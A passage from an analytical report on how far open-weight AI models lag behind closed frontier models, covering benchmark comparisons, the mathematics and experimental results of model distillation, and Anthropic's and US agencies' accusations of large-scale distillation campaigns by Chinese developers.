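| October 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 3 |
| February 2026 | Lambert's judgement | about 6 |
| Spring 2026 | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| Spring 2026 | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 |
| May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 |
| June 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 3.4 |
| August 2026 | SemiAnalysis's tests for agents | 4.8–6 |
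| September 2026 | Task length | 4.4 |
| December 2026 | Progress Index | 2.1 at release, 3.1 a month later |

### Public and private tests

Anyone can train a model on a public test's questions, either deliberately or because the questions appear in text collected from the internet. A developer can also build practice tasks that closely resemble the test, which is legal, common and hard to detect. Lambert thinks that the leading American companies have a better sense of which abilities matter, and that public benchmarks are easier to overfit to. If open developers train on test questions or similar tasks more than closed developers do, public tests will understate the gap.

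Private benchmarks may exaggerate the lag, so the true figure may be somewhat below the eight to ten months they show. To keep the questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty set-up there can lower the models' scores. OpenAI also had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, a supposedly private mathematics benchmark, which could have raised its models' scores.

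The measured gap between open-weight and closed models depends on the choice of tests, as a change to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in October 2026 shows. The index is a weighted average of current tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 when Moonshot announced it, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that no open-weight or soon-to-be open-weight model had ever scored so well against the frontier. Four days later Artificial Analysis replaced several of the tests, so that 60% of the index now came from private questions or answers. Opus 5.5 still scored 58, but Kimi K3.1 Pro fell to 46.

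Private questions don't explain the whole 12-point drop. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists each test's weight and whether its questions are public, so multiplying each weight by the difference in scores shows how many points each test contributes.

| Test | Questions | Weight | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | Public | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 points |
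| HLE-Diamond (expert exam questions) | Public | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (programming) | Private | 15% | 46% | 28% at most | at least 2.7 points |
| CritPt v2 (physics research) | Private | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 points |

The score differences on the other five tests, which make up half the index, roughly cancel out. More than half of the gap comes from two public tests, so the subject of the questions mattered at least as much as their secrecy. Kimi K3.1 Pro is considerably weaker at science and expert knowledge than at running software tools. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reproduces a table of Moonshot's own results that shows a similar pattern. The model trails Opus 5.5 by 25 percentage points on scientific computing but beats it on long programming tasks.

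In programming, open-weight models seem to compare less well with closed ones when the test is private. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score of any model, 67%, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test of work in a computer's command line. On the private FrontierCode, no open-weight model scored above 28%, while Opus 5.5 scored 46%. Training towards the public test is a plausible explanation for this contrast, but probably not a complete one, because the tests also measure different things. FrontierCode measures whether a project's maintainer would accept a change, and a program can work without meeting that standard.

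Results on exam questions are harder to interpret. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 9 points behind Opus 5.5 on the original version of Humanity's Last Exam and 31 points behind on the refined version, HLE-Diamond. The gap might have grown because removing faulty questions revealed more of Opus 5.5's lead, or because Kimi's training helped it more with the older set.

Its predecessor, Kimi K3, shows that an open model can do well on questions it has never seen, even if most do worse. In July, it came second on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work whose files are all private, scoring 1543 against 1574 for Claude Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026). Yet Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot itself had published, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

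Averages can also hide how uneven progress is. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with further post-training. According to Franzen, the added training raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 from 13% to 67%, but only from 47% to 52% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 23% to 25% on an earlier version of the physics test. It seems to have helped much more with multi-step work on a computer than with knowledge.

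Lags in months may be more reliable than gaps in benchmark points. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) removed the benchmarks that seemed contaminated, meaning that models might have seen the questions in training. The ranking of models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998, but the distances between them changed enough to substantially shift Zhu's estimate of falling AI prices. A lag depends mainly on which models outrank which, so removing contaminated benchmarks should affect it less. But a high correlation across a long list of models can hide a few swaps at the top, and a single swap there can change the lag by months.

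### Announcements, weights and unreleased models

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, twelve days before it published the weights. Counting from the announcement cuts the lag from 64 days to 52. The earlier date is the right one for someone who only wants to rent the model from Moonshot, but anyone who wants to run it privately, or to be sure that nobody can withdraw it, has to wait for the weights.

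In the meantime, it was unclear whether to call the model open. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* classed it as proprietary at launch, while the announcement of the new index listed it as the top open-weight model and noted that its weights were still to come. That week, the best model people could download scored 32 on the new index, 26 points behind Opus 5.5 and below even Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored 36. When the weights came out, the gap shrank to about 12 points, though no model had improved. A month later it was still 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

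The dates on the closed side are uncertain too, because companies finish training models well before they release them. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it, and they estimate that Anthropic released Fable 114 days after it finished training Mythos. If Fable 5.1 had a similar delay, Anthropic would have had a model of that standard about 178 days before anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro. This is a fair estimate of Anthropic's lead over everyone who had to wait for the download, but it overstates the lead over Moonshot, which must also have had its model for some time before publishing it.

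Whether to count unreleased models depends on the purpose of the comparison. Customers can't buy them, so they don't affect how much open models limit the prices of closed ones. They matter a great deal to anyone worried about a company using its best models internally, but none of the published estimates of the lag can include them.

### What a steady lag means when capability grows exponentially

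METR, a research organisation, measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, using the time that a skilled person would need. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Fitting trends to METR's data, Mozilla found that the horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months and that open models are 4.4 months behind. The leader can then handle tasks that are longer by a factor of

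2^(lag ÷ doubling time) = 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

As long as neither the lag nor the doubling time changes, this ratio stays the same while the difference in hours keeps growing. Mozilla gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Starting from there:

| | Closed leader | Open model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12 hours | 6.9 hours | 5.1 hours |
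| After 5.5 months | 24 hours | 13.8 hours | 10.2 hours |
| After 11 months | 48 hours | 27.6 hours | 20.4 hours |

The time lag between open-weight models and the best closed models is not growing, but the gap in capability widens every month.

The ratio depends heavily on the lag. It is 1.3 for a two-month lag and 3.1 for a nine-month lag, which is in the middle of the range for private benchmarks. The ECI also suggests a larger ratio than Mozilla's. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, so an average gap of 8 points would mean a time horizon about three times as long. That conversion may have changed since, but 1.74 looks like a low estimate.

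Mozilla also found that the horizon of open models doubles faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That seems unlikely. METR has tested few open models, and those that learn from closed models' outputs should improve more slowly as they get close and have less to copy. Mozilla's summary that either kind of model "does the job" for tasks under eight hours also overstates what open models can do. By the calculation above, the open model fails half the time on tasks of about seven hours.

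### When a few months matter

For many users, a lag of a few months matters only until an open model can do the task they need. If a closed model first became good enough to sort a company's invoices in June and an open model did so in October, paying for the closed one let the company automate the task four months sooner. After that, further progress at the frontier adds little to the task, and the open model will not get worse. *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026) quotes an investor who expects open models eventually to handle 95% of companies' queries. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, compared using frontier AI for everyday work to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods." The 95% figure is a guess, but the idea that open models will be good enough for routine work fits what economic theory suggests.

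Like the price premium, the lag matters most where mistakes are hard to spot, such as when an agent works alone for hours. Open models can also struggle with long documents. Mozilla reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41% on a test of finding several facts scattered through a million tokens of text. On a test of professional work, Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means Fable 5's work would win about 63% of direct comparisons.

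People who use the models every day also notice things that benchmarks miss. Kimi K3 outscored Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose themselves, but they still prefer Fable 5 for their own work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it. On the day Kimi K3 appeared, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that early benchmarks and demonstrations might overstate the model's reliability.

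The same lag in months would mean a larger gap in ability if AI sped up AI research. If better models made researchers productive enough to cut the doubling time from 5.5 months to 2.75, a 4.4-month lag would put the leader ahead by a factor of about 3 instead of 1.74. Open developers could stay the same number of months behind and still fall much further behind in ability, at the time when ability mattered most. Axios reports that Dario Amodei put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber skills, which would be a large gap at that speed.

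Limited access to chips could weaken this effect, because experiments need them and a better research assistant does not supply them. Open models could also weaken it by speeding up research at many other organisations, though those models would be some months older. The main uncertainty is whether a leader's discoveries would add to its own progress faster than rivals could learn of them by reading its papers, hiring its staff or studying its models. Rivals have so far learned of such discoveries within months, but they have always had a released model to study.

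A leader in such a race would have good reason to stop releasing its best models and use them for its own research. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests watching for an acceleration in capability scores as a sign that AI has begun to automate AI research, but public scores would miss an acceleration in models that a company kept to itself. The published lag could even shrink, because open models would keep improving while the best publicly available closed models did not.

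## What distillation experiments show

Open-weight developers have stayed within months of the frontier with much less compute than the leading companies, and distillation is one plausible reason. In experiments, student models learn a teacher model's way of working through problems far more readily than its factual knowledge, and they learn most when they are already capable.

### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

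*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave distillation its name. The aim was to transfer the abilities of a large image or speech model, the teacher, to a smaller student model that needs less compute to run. A trained classifier gives a probability to every possible label, and the probabilities of the wrong labels are informative too. A model may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that is still many times its chance of being a carrot. A student trained only on the correct labels doesn't get this information, so Hinton and colleagues trained students on all of the teacher's probabilities, which they called soft targets.

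In a language model, the labels are tokens. Before writing each one, the model calculates a raw score z for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = e^(z_i / T) / (sum of e^(z_j / T) over all tokens j)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it evens out the probabilities. Suppose only three tokens are possible and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. At a temperature of 2, these become 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. A higher temperature helps when the teacher is almost certain, because at the normal temperature the difference between a chance of one in a million and one in a billion hardly affects training.

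Now suppose that the student gives the same three tokens 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which takes the teacher's probability times ln(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability) for each token and adds up the results:

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693 ≈ 0.085 nats

A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms. Zero nats would mean perfect agreement. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the number of nats, here by raising the score of the first token and lowering the scores of the other two. The same happens at every position in the training text.

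If the right answers are known, the student can learn from them as well. Hinton and colleagues combined the two:

loss = w × T² × (mismatch with the teacher at temperature T) + (1 − w) × (mismatch with the right answer at temperature 1)

The best results came with most of the weight, w, on the teacher. The factor T² compensates for a higher temperature, which weakens the teacher's influence on the student's parameters by roughly the same factor.

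On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller one also trained on the large network's soft targets (the probabilities it assigned to each digit), it made 74 errors, which closed about 91% of the gap. In another run, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the smaller network's training data. After they corrected its tendency to predict 3 too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of a 3 that the large network assigned to images of other digits.

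### Text alone, and graded attempts

Customers of a closed model usually receive its text without the probabilities. In the example above, the teacher writes the first token 70% of the time, and each time the student trains as if that token were the only right answer. Over many samples, these corrections average out to those the probabilities would have given, because the teacher writes each token as often as its probability implies. An outsider can therefore learn the same thing from text, but needs more examples because the signal is noisier.

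Learning from a teacher's text has another weakness, the one behind the compounding errors that Taboga expected in long tasks: the student gets no examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation deals with it by having the student write the attempt and the teacher grade it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a form of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) in which the teacher supplies the reward. For each token that the student writes, the reward is

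ln(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability)

If the student in the example writes the first token, the reward is ln(0.7/0.5) = +0.34, and training makes that token more likely. If it writes the third, the reward is ln(0.1/0.2) = −0.69, and training makes that token less likely. The average reward over the student's own choices is −0.092, which is the negative of the "reverse" KL divergence. Reverse KL swaps the two models in the ordinary, "forward" KL, so it weights each disagreement by how often the student would write the token instead of how often the teacher would.

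Ordinary reinforcement learning often gives one reward for a whole attempt, so rewarding every token speeds up learning considerably. But the standard method needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the developer's own model wrote. *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions newer variants that work without these probabilities, but with the standard method, the developer has to run the teacher itself unless the teacher's owner provides them. Every strong open-weight release therefore gives other developers a teacher that they can use more fully than a closed one.

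### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

The first models trained to imitate a leading chatbot seemed much more capable than they were. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. On 255 prompts, about 70 crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

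Training on imitation data did not improve the student models' scores on benchmarks of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, and sometimes lowered them, however much data the researchers added. The students learned to write confident, well-organised answers that were often wrong, and crowd workers without specialist knowledge missed the errors.

Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. After training on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to one type of factual question, a student model came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that type. Starting from a larger model helped far more than adding imitation data. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers should focus on better base models, which have only been through pre-training.

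### The DeepSeek-R1 students

Distillation looked more promising in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek fine-tuned open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on about 800,000 samples generated with R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek trained these student models on text alone, with no reinforcement learning of their own. The table compares the Qwen students with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

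| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

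AIME is a difficult American school mathematics competition, and MATH-500 is a set of mostly easier competition problems. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

The largest student scored 91% as high as R1 on AIME. The smallest scored three times as high as GPT-4o on the same test but well below it on science and programming. AIME scores fell by only three points between the 32- and 14-billion-parameter students, less than one problem out of 30. They fell by another 14 points at 7 billion parameters and another 27 at 1.5 billion.

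The 32-billion-parameter student mainly saves memory, since it has about a twentieth as many weights to store as R1. It does almost as much calculation per token, because R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

DeepSeek also tested whether a model of that size could do as well without a teacher. It trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME and 55.0% on GPQA Diamond, while the distilled student scored 72.6% and 62.1%. At that size, distillation worked better than reinforcement learning and took much less compute.

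By Epoch AI's count, DeepSeek's samples came to about 4 billion tokens, some 27 times the largest set that Gudibande and colleagues used in 2023. The samples contained worked reasoning, whereas the earlier data was mostly chat. The students also started from better base models. DeepSeek did not test these changes separately, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

*DistillGuard* (2026) tested nine ways of altering a teacher's output to make it harder to copy. Removing the teacher's reasoning cut the effectiveness of distillation on MATH-500 to 46% of its level with unaltered output, but made little difference on two other benchmarks. None of the other alterations reduced effectiveness by more than 7% on any test.

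The R1 results overturned the 2023 claim that cheap imitation transfers only style, at least for problems with checkable answers. They did less to weaken the rest of the 2023 argument, since the distilled models also started from better base models and were still weak on factual knowledge.

### Why the losses differ from test to test

The R1 students seem to lose little on MATH-500 partly because its problems are so easy that good models score nearly as high as very good ones. Low scores on GPQA Diamond overstate a model's ability, because the questions have four options and guessing scores 25%. The smallest student scores 33.8%, so it keeps only about a fifth of R1's advantage over guessing.

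GPQA also requires knowledge of biology, physics and chemistry. A set of 800,000 samples covers only a fraction of that knowledge, and a small model can store less of it. Consistent with this, the 70-billion-parameter Llama student beat the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student on GPQA (65.2% to 62.1%) but scored slightly lower on AIME. The comparison is loose because the two students started from different base models.

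In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) separated facts from reasoning more cleanly. They invented 25 "facts", each a table that assigns a random digit to every pair of digits, so a model can only answer by memorising the table. The students first learned 20 of the tables and how to apply them in a chain, using each result in the next step. One teacher then learned the other five tables. Another learned to solve branching problems, which required working out separate parts and combining them.

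Tang and Yang then trained students on each teacher through on-policy distillation with reverse KL, and only the skill at branching problems transferred well. On average across four models, students of the reasoning teacher solved 79.1% of branching problems with new structures, compared with 0.7% for a control group. Students of the teacher with knowledge of the extra tables correctly answered only 13.1% of simple questions about those tables.

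The direction of the KL divergence explains much of the difference. Reverse KL corrects the student on its own outputs, which almost never include a fact it hasn't learned. Training therefore penalizes its wrong guesses without teaching it the right answer. With forward KL, recall rose from 11% to 54% in one model and from 33% to 94% in another.

Tang and Yang found a similar pattern on real questions, though the gain in reasoning was small. One teacher correctly answered 85% of a set of questions about 2026, but its student's score fell from 11.3% to 9.6%. In mathematics, a student whose teacher scored 43.8% improved from 17.4% to 23.9%. It solved 13 more of the 201 problems, closing about a quarter of the gap with its teacher.

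None of this carries over directly to the R1 students, because training on a teacher's text is closer to forward KL. They seem more likely to be limited by the coverage of the samples and by their own size. Poor recall also matters less when a model can look things up on the web or in its owner's documents.

### How much compute distillation saves

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026), Anson Ho estimated how much distillation helps a developer. Many Chinese and open-weight developers have roughly a tenth of the compute of the leading American companies. Distillation can help them narrow the gap, unlike a technique that helps everyone equally, because the leaders have no stronger model to copy.

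Ho starts with the Qwen students of R1. For the scores they reached, they needed several times less pre-training compute than usual on GPQA and at least a hundred times less on MATH. Such different answers suggest that the saving depends heavily on how well the training data suits the test. (Ho describes these students as trained on R1's probabilities. DeepSeek's own account is that they trained on generated samples, which makes them better evidence of what an outsider can do.)

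Ho therefore looks for savings that hold across many abilities, with the student keeping about 95% of the original performance. There are two main pieces of evidence:

- Olmo 3, a fully open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on six times fewer tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so this is about a sixfold saving. Distillation was only one part of the method, so Ho treats six as an upper limit on its contribution.
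- OpenAI's "mini" models run fast enough to suggest that they have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

The second is weaker evidence. Human preferences are the kind of measure that misled people in 2023, and having fewer parameters makes a model cheaper to run but doesn't show what it cost to train. Ho concludes, with little confidence, that distillation can reduce compute several-fold but probably not tenfold. If it reduced compute by a factor of four, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would still be behind by a factor of 2.5.

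The saving also seems to apply mainly to final training runs, while companies such as MiniMax and Zhipu use much more of their compute for experiments. But the data is fairly easy to get. DeepSeek's 4 billion tokens are only a twenty-fifth of what MiniMax may have collected from Claude, if Anthropic's allegations are right.

Ho gives several caveats. A student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher is unlikely to keep the same broad range of abilities. OpenAI's mini models are often worse at tasks that rely on recalling facts, and distilled models may be tuned to particular benchmarks. Closed companies could also keep their best models to themselves. A student that has to reason well in many settings will probably need large-scale reinforcement learning of its own.

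JustRL-1.5B supports that last point. Its developers trained R1's smallest student further with reinforcement learning. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting model scores only slightly below R1's 7-billion-parameter student in mathematics. Reinforcement learning therefore closed most of the gap between the smallest student and one almost five times its size.

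### When a stronger teacher is a worse one

A small student often learns less from a very large teacher than from a medium-sized one. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found that each student has a best teacher size, above which a larger teacher makes the student worse. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an example in which small students learned more from a weaker teacher's short reasoning than from a frontier model's long, elaborate reasoning. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) concluded that a model with 0.6 billion parameters could not make good use of guidance from a much larger one, but a model with 1.7 billion could learn from a teacher with 8 billion.

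Li and colleagues showed that training on a higher-scoring teacher can make a student worse. They first used on-policy distillation to train JustRL-1.5B with an earlier version of itself, from before its reinforcement learning, as the teacher. It lost everything it had gained from the reinforcement learning. They then used R1's 7-billion-parameter student as the teacher, which scores slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B, and JustRL-1.5B fell to about the same level as in the first experiment. Both teachers came from the same training process, so they pushed it back towards the same behaviour. Li and colleagues conclude that a teacher should reason similarly to its student but have learned something the student has not.

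*What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch in agents that work in a computer's command line. The researchers trained Qwen3 students on each of four teachers' solutions to 8,100 tasks that all four had solved, then tested teachers and students on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

| Teacher | Teacher's score | Average turns per solution | 8-billion student | 32-billion student |
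|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 3.8 | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 5.4 | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 6.7 | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 7.3 | 10.5% | 20.6% |

Claude was the strongest teacher but produced the weakest students, while DeepSeek-V3.2, the weakest teacher, produced the strongest. Claude often went straight to the solution. DeepSeek looked at files before changing them and checked the results afterwards, which gave its students a procedure to follow on new tasks. Length alone does not explain DeepSeek's advantage, since its longest successful solutions made worse training data than its shortest. When the researchers hid the steps in which DeepSeek inspected its surroundings, the larger student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%. That test exaggerates the effect, because it also removed a lot of training material. When they hid equal numbers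 of steps, the score fell to 17.2% if the steps were relevant inspections and to 19.1% if they were chosen at random.

Even training on 2,500 of DeepSeek's failed attempts brought the larger student to 16.1%, slightly higher than its score after training on 8,100 of Claude's successful ones. So open-weight developers may not need the best closed model as a teacher, which could make distillation more useful against concentration. But the best student scored only about half as high as a teacher that was itself far from the frontier.

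Small differences in format can also matter. In *Hybrid-Gym* (2026), students that trained on successful solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini got worse, because o3-mini often put its reasoning and actions in separate turns. The students learned to produce reasoning and never use their tools. Merging each pair into a single turn fixed the problem.

### Teaching agents to work on longer tasks

*SWE-OPD* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested on-policy distillation on software repair. The student model, Qwen3.5-9B, tried to fix bugs in real projects, and a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, graded every token the student wrote.

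| Training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9% | 35.9% | 43.0% |
| Copying the teacher's attempts | 54.8% | 34.5% | 40.5% |
| On-policy, one graded token per position | 61.7% | 37.9% | 45.2% |
| On-policy, many candidate tokens per position | 60.5% | 39.4% | 45.8% |

Copying the teacher's attempts made the student worse, though the comparison is a little unfair because He and colleagues included the failed attempts. They expect copying only the successful ones to work better. On-policy distillation produced modest gains of two to four points.

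In a version that used less compute, the student made all its attempts at the start and the teacher graded them once. This took 416 GPU-hours, or 13 hours on 32 chips, which a university group could afford. The student still beat its untrained version on all three tests. In the same study, GLM-4.5-Air improved by 2.6 to 4.6 points with a teacher from DeepSeek, and by 0.5 to 3.0 points with a newer model from its own family. This fits the view that a teacher needs to offer something new to the student.

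On-policy distillation can also fail without obvious warning. When He and colleagues used the version with many candidate tokens on GLM-4.5-Air, the loss kept falling while the model began to repeat itself. Li and colleagues found that a teacher's grades become less reliable towards the end of a long attempt, and they doubt that the method will work well on very long tasks, which is where the frontier is advancing.

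An agent can also improve without any change to its weights. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses*, count it as distillation when a teacher's know-how ends up in written instructions or in the software that runs the agent. Yuan, Li and Gonzalez (2026), in *D-Skill*, had a language model compare a teacher's and a student's attempts at the same tasks and write down the lessons. The student then read the resulting document before each new task. They measured the result as

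share of the gap closed = (student's new score − old score) / (teacher's score − old score)

The open-weight Qwen3.6-35B-A3B improved from 28.0% to 71.7% on spreadsheet tasks with a document of lessons from 99 such tasks. Its teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 79.3%, so the document closed 85% of the gap between the two models. Across spreadsheets, a text-based household game and chess puzzles, the share of the gap closed ranged from 75% to 95%.

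These figures are less surprising than they look because, for the spreadsheets and the household game, Yuan and colleagues had given the teachers their own skill document to widen the gap between them and the students. Part of what the students lacked was therefore a set of instructions, which another document could supply. In chess, where the teachers had no such document, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 41.2% to 52.5% with lessons from Claude Sonnet 5, which scored 56.2%. So a weaker model with good notes may come close to a stronger one on narrow, repetitive work, but nobody has shown that notes can replace broad ability.

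### Can a student surpass its teacher?

Student models have outscored their teachers in several experiments, mostly when the two were the same size. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), a teacher trained on school mathematics problems scored 20.5%. An identical student without that training scored 14.4% before distillation and higher than the teacher afterward.

Yang, Liu and colleagues went further by making the student overshoot. They compare the teacher with a reference model, usually the student before training, and exaggerate the difference between them:

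ln(student's target) = ln(teacher) + (λ − 1) × (ln(teacher) − ln(reference))

With λ = 1, this is ordinary distillation. With λ = 1.5 and the three-token example from earlier, the student's target is about (0.78, 0.15, 0.07), which is further from its starting point than the teacher's (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). If the teacher's training moved it in a good direction, going a little further may help. Yang, Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to turn copies of a 4-billion-parameter model into specialists in mathematics and programming, then distilled the specialists back into the original. The combined model beat each specialist in that specialist's field.

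Pushing the student too far in the direction of the teacher's preferences is risky because those preferences are only a rough guide to what is correct. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) notes that a single setting for the whole text can drive the student to extremes and make its output collapse.

An open-weight developer chasing a closed model is in a different position from these students, whose teachers were specialist versions of themselves. The specialists gained new abilities through reinforcement learning, and distillation then combined those abilities in one model. This approach is useful in practice, and according to Li and colleagues, the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all use on-policy distillation in post-training. It also means that some of the distillation behind open-weight models does not depend on closed companies. But it does not let a developer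 overtake a much stronger teacher by copying alone. DeepSeek drew a similar conclusion from its R1 students, writing that further advances may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning, both of which take a great deal of compute.

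## What companies and governments report about distillation of closed models

Experiments show how much a student model can learn from a teacher, but almost all the evidence on how much open-weight developers have actually learned from closed models comes from interested parties. Anthropic and OpenAI lose sales when a rival copies their models, and American security agencies want the United States to keep its lead in AI. The accused companies have mostly said nothing in public.

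### Anthropic's two reports

In its first detailed accusation, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic said they mainly wanted to copy Claude's skill at coding, using tools and working as an agent. It said DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which can supply the rewards for reinforcement learning.

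Anthropic based these claims on IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had noticed the same activity. Anthropic traced some accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek, and found that metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These details are specific enough to make the accusation plausible, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying logs, so outsiders cannot check who was behind the accounts.

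The September edition of Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven Chinese companies. The daily averages below are its totals divided by the number of days.

| Developer | February report | September report | Period of the September figure | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
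| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no figure | – | – |
| SenseTime | – | no figure | – | – |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than 11 times the February total. Some of the increase may come from better detection. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reported that in June Anthropic had attributed 28.8 million exchanges over about six weeks to Alibaba. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from SCSP, an American think tank worried about the practice, still describes the earlier counts as companies' allegations that nobody has independently verified.

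Some exchanges also had uses other than producing training examples. Zhipu made over 3 million requests in ten days, but Anthropic believes that most of them were for cleaning up data Zhipu had already collected. Alibaba used Claude to help develop its training infrastructure as well as to produce training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot did this almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period and kept at least some of the answers for training. If Anthropic is right, some people who thought they were judging Moonshot's Kimi models were judging Claude, which is a reason to trust tests on downloaded weights over impressions of the hosted service.

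Epoch AI's rough estimate of how much data MiniMax collected implies about 7,700 tokens per exchange. At that rate, Alibaba's exchanges would total more than a trillion tokens, nearly 300 times as many as DeepSeek used to train the smaller models it distilled from R1.

### The American agencies and OpenAI

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That inference is weak because large campaigns show that the companies valued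 the data, but not how much it improved their models.

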